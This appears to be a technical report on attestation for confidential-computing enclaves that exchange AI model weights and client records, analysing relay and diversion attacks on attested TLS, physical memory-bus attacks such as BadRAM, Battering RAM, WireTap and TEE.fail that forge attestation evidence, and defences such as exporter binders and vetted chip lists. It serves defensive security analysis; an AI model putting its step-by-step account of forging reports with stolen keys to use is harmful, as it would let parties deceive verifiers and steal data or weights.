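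Kolga and Albers generate the TLS key inside the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which runs at the enclave's most privileged level. The proxy receives a handle for requesting signatures, but never the key itself. An attacker who reads the proxy's memory gets nothing that would work on another machine. If the SVSM fails to start, the proxy exits instead of falling back to a key in ordinary memory. Google Cloud offered this as a preview in June 2026.

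An intruder who controls the proxy can still request signatures through the handle and continue a relay until someone removes them. Kolga and Albers acknowledge this kind of misuse and rely on monitoring to detect it. The SVSM also cannot protect the key from a host that breaks SEV-SNP itself.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends releasing a secret only after attestation, a method that his company, Anjuna, sells. It resembles the AWS shortcut in which a key service gives the same secret to each enclave that passes its checks. An impostor without the secret cannot join, no matter which reports it forwards.

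This moves the problem to the moment of release. The service has to encrypt the secret for the enclave, usually with a key named in the enclave's report, and if that key has leaked, the impostor gets the secret. Van Lare also argues that diversion becomes impossible because an impostor's machine "could not attest". But an impostor can attest by running the right image on a genuine chip, which is how diversion works. The service therefore also has to check who operates the enclave. The method does mean that only each release of the secret needs protecting, rather than every connection.

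**Operator certificates.** B can require both the attestation report and an ordinary certificate for the company's name. The company gives certificates only to enclaves it runs, so an impostor's copy of the enclave has none. The same key must appear in the certificate and the report, or an impostor could combine the company's certificate with a report from another machine. The exported-authenticator design meets this condition because its binder includes the certificate's public key.

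The certificate protects B from strangers, who can run A's image but cannot get the company's certificate. The report protects B from the company itself, which can get a certificate for any server, because a modified program would have the wrong measurement. Neither prevents the company from moving A to another data centre without telling the organisation. B could accept only known CHIP_ID values, though the draft raises the question of how a client would learn the legitimate ones. A VLEK signature narrows the location to one cloud provider. Kolga and Albers's design has no certificate authority, which they present as a strength, but this leaves it open to diversion unless the client already knows which chip or key to expect.

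| Remedy | Relay with a stolen TLS key | Diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exporter value in the report | Stops it, if B compares the value | No effect |
| Evidence after the handshake, covering only the public key | No effect | No effect |
| TLS key in an SVSM | Prevents theft of the key, but not its misuse | No effect |
| Secret released after attestation | Depends on how the service protects the release | Stops it only if the service checks the operator |
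| Operator's certificate | No effect if the stolen key is the certificate's | Stops strangers, but not the operator |

For enclaves A and B, the exporter value and the operator's certificate complement each other best. An SVSM also helps by making the key harder to steal. None of these measures helps against a stolen chip key.

### When both ends attest

The published analysis does not cover a connection like the one between A and B. Its ProVerif models include only an attested server and a client that checks it, although Sardar presents the work as a study of AI agents that communicate with one another. Sardar and colleagues write that they make no claims about other configurations. The models also leave out handshakes that use a key the two ends already share.

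Attestation in both directions raises questions that these models do not cover. Each enclave signs evidence while it is still deciding whether to trust the other, and an impostor may be able to use one exchange to obtain something it needs for the other. A pair like A and B therefore needs its own formal model before anybody relies on the combined protocol. If both enclaves run the same image, that model must also show that an impostor cannot send an enclave's own evidence back to it and have it accepted. Each enclave can apply the exporter and certificate checks to the other, and there is no obvious reason why they would fail in the second direction, but relay attacks were not obvious to the designers of attestation during the handshake either.

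## What can someone with physical access to the server do?

Enclave B relies on the company's certificate to keep strangers from posing as enclave A, and on A's attestation report to keep the company from swapping A's program for another. The report protects against a swap only if the company cannot forge it. A company that owns A's server can open the case and attach equipment to the memory, and four attacks from 2024 and 2025 show that this may be enough to forge a report. If the organisation instead runs enclave A on its own server and premises, the company is at risk, because the organisation has physical access to the machine that holds the company's weights.

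### The open wires between processor and memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules, so anyone who taps the wires between them sees only ciphertext. An attacker can tap these wires with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. SEV-SNP's reverse map table does not protect against an interposer, because it restricts what the processor will do with a page and has no control over the module.

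The ciphertext is still useful to an attacker because the encryption is deterministic and has no protection of its own against replay. Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs had neither weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls the design of today's server chips a step back. Intel chose that design to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

For years the equipment for tapping a server's memory bus seemed too expensive for most attackers. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed in 2020 that such a tap reveals which addresses an enclave uses. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of the setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

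### Two addresses for one place in memory

Every memory module contains a small chip that stores the module's size for the processor to read. In the BadRAM attack, made public in December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham doubled the size stored on this chip. The processor then had two addresses for each location in the module. The reverse map table protected an enclave's page under one address, but the host could reach the same bytes through the other.

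The attack used about $10 of equipment and fully compromised SEV-SNP's attestation, according to SecurityWeek. Wilke (2025), one of the researchers, writes in his doctoral thesis that it let them forge SEV-SNP reports and that Intel's SGX and TDX had countermeasures.

According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3015, December 2024* (2024), BadRAM affects third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. It works on both DDR4 and DDR5, the two current generations of server memory. TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed* adds that some manufacturers leave the chip on the memory module unlocked, so an attacker can change it with software alone. That probably explains why AMD treated this flaw differently from the later ones. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* gives it a CVE number and a medium severity score of 5.3. AMD also released firmware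 updates and recommended modules that lock the chip. Enclave B can require the updated firmware by checking the version numbers in A's report.

The repair looks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. In 2025, several of the same researchers built an interposer for DDR4 memory that behaves normally during startup and creates the duplicates later, at the flip of a switch (The Hacker News, 2025). They called the attack Battering RAM, and the device costs about $50.

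Their conference abstract, reposted by the blog cysecstream (2026), says they could read and write protected memory at will on Intel's server version of SGX, and that they extracted the key the platform uses for remote attestation. It also says they bypassed SEV-SNP's attestation on AMD machines with the latest firmware. KU Leuven says these results show that the hardware is still exposed after the software fixes for BadRAM.

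AMD plans no mitigation because the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's published threat model (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025). Intel also declined to issue a CVE. It pointed to an optional mode that adds a cryptographic checksum to memory, but the researchers attacked third-generation Xeon processors, and Intel lists the mode for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

### Recognising encrypted values

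WireTap, also from 2025, uses an interposer that reads memory traffic without changing anything in memory. A program that signs a message handles its private key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. An attacker who knows what each value looks like when encrypted can recognise the one in use and rebuild the key piece by piece. Signing code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the key is also vulnerable.

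Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used WireTap to extract the attestation key from an SGX server with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the attack at under $1,000. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality, that Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, and that both SGX and SEV are easy to break this way.

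The same group extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail, published in October 2025. The attack takes about three minutes and requires control of the host's kernel as well as access to the hardware, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A server's owner already has both.

Chuang and colleagues attacked an AMD Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding switched on and recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it was running in a confidential VM. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack because the interposer reads the encrypted bytes from the wires.

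| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Chips affected | Result | Vendor's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4, DDR5 | About $10 | EPYC, third and fourth generation | Forged SEV-SNP reports | Firmware updates, advice to use locked modules |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Third-generation Xeon, EPYC with DDR4 | SGX attestation key, SEV-SNP attestation bypassed | Out of scope for both |
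| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Xeon | SGX attestation key | Out of scope, no CVE |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, EPYC Zen 5 | SGX and TDX attestation key, keys inside a confidential VM on AMD | Out of scope for both |

The Xeon generations for TEE.fail come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The researchers ran their own experiments on the fifth.

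### False evidence from a fully patched machine

Intel's evidence depends on the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the key that signs quotes. An SGX enclave written by Intel handles the PCK on the main processor, so values that depend on the key pass through ordinary memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted a PCK from a machine listed as fully up to date in Intel's data. They used it to certify their own signing key, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. A verifier that sets minimum versions would have accepted all of these reports.

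They then tested what an attacker could do with the stolen key in real systems. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, uses TDX so that users do not have to trust the people who run its servers. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets, trade ahead of users and profit without detection.

Their second target was dstack, a tool for running containers under TDX, including containers that use a GPU. The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, while the workload ran without protection. They did not need to break the GPU, because when the processor's report is false, the GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

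An attacker can also use the interposer to extract an application's own secrets, so better protection of the attestation key would not solve the problem. All validators in the Secret blockchain network share one master key, which they keep inside SGX enclaves. The researchers extracted a single node's private key from its enclave, without touching the attestation system, and used it to obtain the master key, so compromising one machine exposed the entire network. The company and the organisation should therefore avoid giving every copy of A and B the same long-lived secret.

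AMD's signing key, the VCEK, is harder to reach because it stays in the secure processor, and none of the four attacks extracted it. BadRAM instead made the chip itself sign a false report, so the forger needs the altered server for each forgery. That does little to stop a forger who owns the server.

Researchers have extracted keys from older AMD chips in other ways. Shen and Qin describe a 2021 attack in which Buhren and colleagues disturbed a processor's voltage supply and extracted the secrets behind the signing keys on Zen 1 to Zen 3. In April 2026, Shen and Qin told AMD about the last step of their own software-only attack on Zen 3. AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action, since the attack starts from a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That earlier disclosure does not protect a verifier, because a server's owner can reinstall the old firmware.

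### How far one stolen key reaches

Suppose B accepts evidence for A from any genuine chip with current firmware, and the company wants to read B's records. The company can buy a second server and extract the key from its chip, because the key doesn't have to come from the server that runs A.

1. B connects to an ordinary computer at the company and sends a nonce.
2. The computer writes a report with A's published measurement, debugging off, current versions and the correct binder for this connection, and signs it with the stolen key.
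3. It adds a GPU report that covers the same nonce, from a genuine GPU in another room.
4. Every check succeeds, and B sends its records to a machine with no protection.

The exporter binder does not help, because the connection ends at the machine that produced the report, so there is no relay to detect. The operator's certificate does not help either, because the company holds it legitimately.

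| Who receives the false evidence | Who might send it | What they lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave B | The company, posing as A | Every record that B sends |
| Enclave A | The organisation, posing as B | Control over which client program queries the model |
| The company, before it releases the weights | The organisation, posing as a new copy of A | The complete weights, at once |

The last case is the worst because a company can't take back weights it has released, whereas records leak one question at a time and an organisation that becomes suspicious can stop sending them. An attacker can't use a stolen attestation key to decrypt connections recorded earlier or to access the memory of other enclaves, so the records that B never sends stay safe. But in a group whose members rely on each other's checks, one forged member could vouch for others.

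None of this requires an attack on A's real server. An attestation report certifies the processor model, its microcode version and what it launched, but contains no evidence of where the processor is, as Rezabek (2026) points out. If B accepts any genuine chip, an attacker can pick the easiest one to break. Suppose that B accepts n chips and that each has an independent chance p of having lost its key:

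chance that at least one accepted key is stolen = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that one chip in 100,000 has leaked its key. The chance that a policy accepts at least one leaked key is about 0.01 percent if it accepts ten chips and 99.995 percent if it accepts a million. This calculation understates the risk of the broad policy, because an attacker can also buy a used server and extract its key.

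B can at least refuse the chips that are easiest to attack. These include Zen 3 chips, from which software can extract the root seed, and third-generation Xeons, which WireTap and Battering RAM broke. TEE.fail still works against much of the remaining hardware.

### Revoking a stolen key

Intel publishes revocation lists for the certificates behind its evidence, so it could revoke a stolen PCK. But AMD's list doesn't seem to support revoking a single chip, so B would have to keep its own list of chips to refuse.

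Either vendor can revoke the stolen key only after learning of the theft. A forged report looks like a genuine one, and a careful thief would use the key only against the party it wants to deceive. Publishing the key, or selling it to many people, would make discovery far more likely. Revocation is therefore more useful against a leak that spreads than against a company that quietly reads one customer's records. It also doesn't protect records that B has already sent.

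### Accepting only known chips

A better approach is for B to decide in advance which chips it accepts. Chip identifiers suit this purpose because they stay the same when firmware updates change the signing keys. An earlier difficulty was how B would learn the right identifiers, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation managing the machines should sign them:

1. The operator collects evidence from each of its servers, checks it against the chip vendor's root certificate and reads the chip's identifier.
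2. It issues a certificate that contains the identifier and the type of TEE.
3. B appraises A's report as usual, then checks the operator's certificate and compares the two identifiers.

Accepting reports only from a list of known chips stops forged reports as well as genuine ones from other machines. A thief with a stolen key can write anything in a report, but the vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, and that chip isn't on the list. On AMD, this protection holds only for reports signed with a VCEK. A provider's machines share a VLEK, and its certificate doesn't identify a chip, so a thief with a VLEK could put any chip's identifier in a report.

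Sakurai built a tool that covers SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and less than 10 on the others. No Arm hardware was available, so the Arm figure comes from an emulator. The operator can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip vendor, for example when it sells a server.

The design assumes that nobody hostile ever had physical access to the listed machines. If someone extracted a processor's key in transit or under a previous owner, the processor would join the list with its key already stolen. Sakurai leaves preventing this to the operator's purchasing rules.

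Sakurai also claims that the method mitigates both diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS. The claim about diversion is sound, since an impostor's copy of A would run on an unlisted chip. The claim about relay assumes that a TLS key can leak only through physical access. But a bug in A's server program could also leak the key, and evidence relayed from the real A would contain an approved identifier, so B still needs the exporter binder.

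### Who vouches for the machine

If the company signs the list of chips on which A may run, B can verify only that A runs on the company's machines. That gives no protection when the company is the suspect, because it has physical access to those machines. The list is useful to B only if it comes from someone who controls the building and has no interest in the records, such as a cloud provider.

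*Proof of Cloud* (2025) makes this argument for a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It treats the data centre as a neutral third party that both sides trust, on the grounds that a provider caught opening servers would ruin its reputation. DCEA combines the processor's report with a second root of trust from the infrastructure's owner, such as a TPM chip. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* presents the same design. Flashbots is a research group working on Ethereum, where location matters especially because anybody can offer a server from anywhere.

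| Method | Who vouches | Platforms | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLEK | A cloud provider enrolled with AMD | SEV-SNP | Many machines share one key |
| Google's host registry | Google | TDX | Covers only Google's machines |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | The owner may be the counterparty |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA | The same, if the counterparty signs |
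| DCEA | The data centre's operator | Confidential VMs | Needs a TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations by majority vote | Chips with a verified identifier | Registration takes effort |

Google's registry is the simplest to use. According to Flashbots, a verifier takes the platform identifier from the certificate in a TDX quote and looks it up in a public list to see whether the machine belongs to Google. Intel's version of the signed list is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The Proof of Cloud Alliance may send members to see a machine in person and attach tamper-evident radio tags.

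Sakurai, comparing DCEA with his own design, objects that DCEA inherits the weaknesses of TPMs and is slow. A statement takes about 550 milliseconds from a hardware TPM and 300 from a virtual one, but this delay would hardly matter to A and B at the start of a long connection.

Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) mentions a rough estimate of the machine's location as an alternative to cryptographic proof. An estimate based on network delays cannot be precise, because a signal in optical fibre covers about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond. Location estimates also fail against a stolen key, since the thief can rent an ordinary server in the right data centre and sign false reports there. IETF's *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an internet draft, proposes hardware-backed evidence that a workload is inside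 an approved zone, without revealing its coordinates. That could show that the organisation's records stay in the right country, but not who can open the server. In a shared data centre, that may be a customer who owns the machine.

All these methods mean that the organisation has to trust the operator again, though for less than before. The provider's remote administrators still cannot read B's memory, but the organisation has to believe that the provider guards its buildings and will not attack its own customers' machines or let a government do so. On their *TEE.fail* poster, Chuang and colleagues likewise tell users to make sure they trust their cloud.

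### Repairs that need new hardware

Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel's checksum mode can catch an interposer that alters data, but not a passive one that only reads it. Preventing passive attacks requires encryption that gives a different result on every write, and storing the counters for that encryption limited the older SGX.

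*SecDDR* (2022) proposes authenticating the traffic between the processor and each memory module. The two would agree on a secret key for this whenever the server starts or somebody replaces a module. A device placed between them could then no longer change or replay data unnoticed. Memory makers would have to build the necessary logic into their modules and certify each one, and someone monitoring the traffic could still see the pattern of reads and writes.

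Manufacturers have begun to address physical attacks. Intel (2026) describes encryption with integrity protection, checks for duplicate memory addresses and an indication of who owns a TEE. AMD mentions physical-attack mitigations for the EPYC 9006 but gives no details, so B's developers cannot yet tell whether to require that chip. Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

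### When the counterparty owns the machine

There is a reasonable argument for relying on attestation even when the company owns A's server. Without attestation, a single administrator could switch on logging and later call it a mistake. Getting the same records from an attested server requires someone to buy or build an interposer, take control of the host's kernel and forge evidence, which is hard to explain to a court as an accident. A known company under contract, with staff who might talk, may well decide that the records are not worth the effort and risk. Attestation also still protects the organisation from intruders who break into the company's network and from employees who never enter the server room. If B accepts only one listed chip, the company has to break the machine that contains it, and an inspector can visit that machine.

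However, the server's owner has the most time and privacy to attack it, and often the strongest motive. The equipment costs less than $1,000, and after a few minutes with the machine the owner may have a key that works anywhere. No field in the attestation report reveals the theft, and running the latest firmware makes no difference. The BuilderNet result shows that an operator with money at stake could cheat undetected, so fear of discovery is a weak deterrent. The organisation may also be worse off than with no attestation if it trusts a valid report and sends records it would otherwise have kept on its own systems.

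The second argument is stronger whenever a single successful attack would be irreversible or very profitable. A company should not rely on attestation alone when sending valuable weights to a server that its customer owns. Attestation is a reasonable extra safeguard when an organisation sends routine records to a counterparty with a contract and a reputation to protect, provided the organisation would have been nearly willing to send them without it. If neither case applies, the two parties can rent A's server from a provider that neither controls and have B accept only chips on a list that the provider has vouched for. The company would then check A's chip against the same list before releasing the weights.
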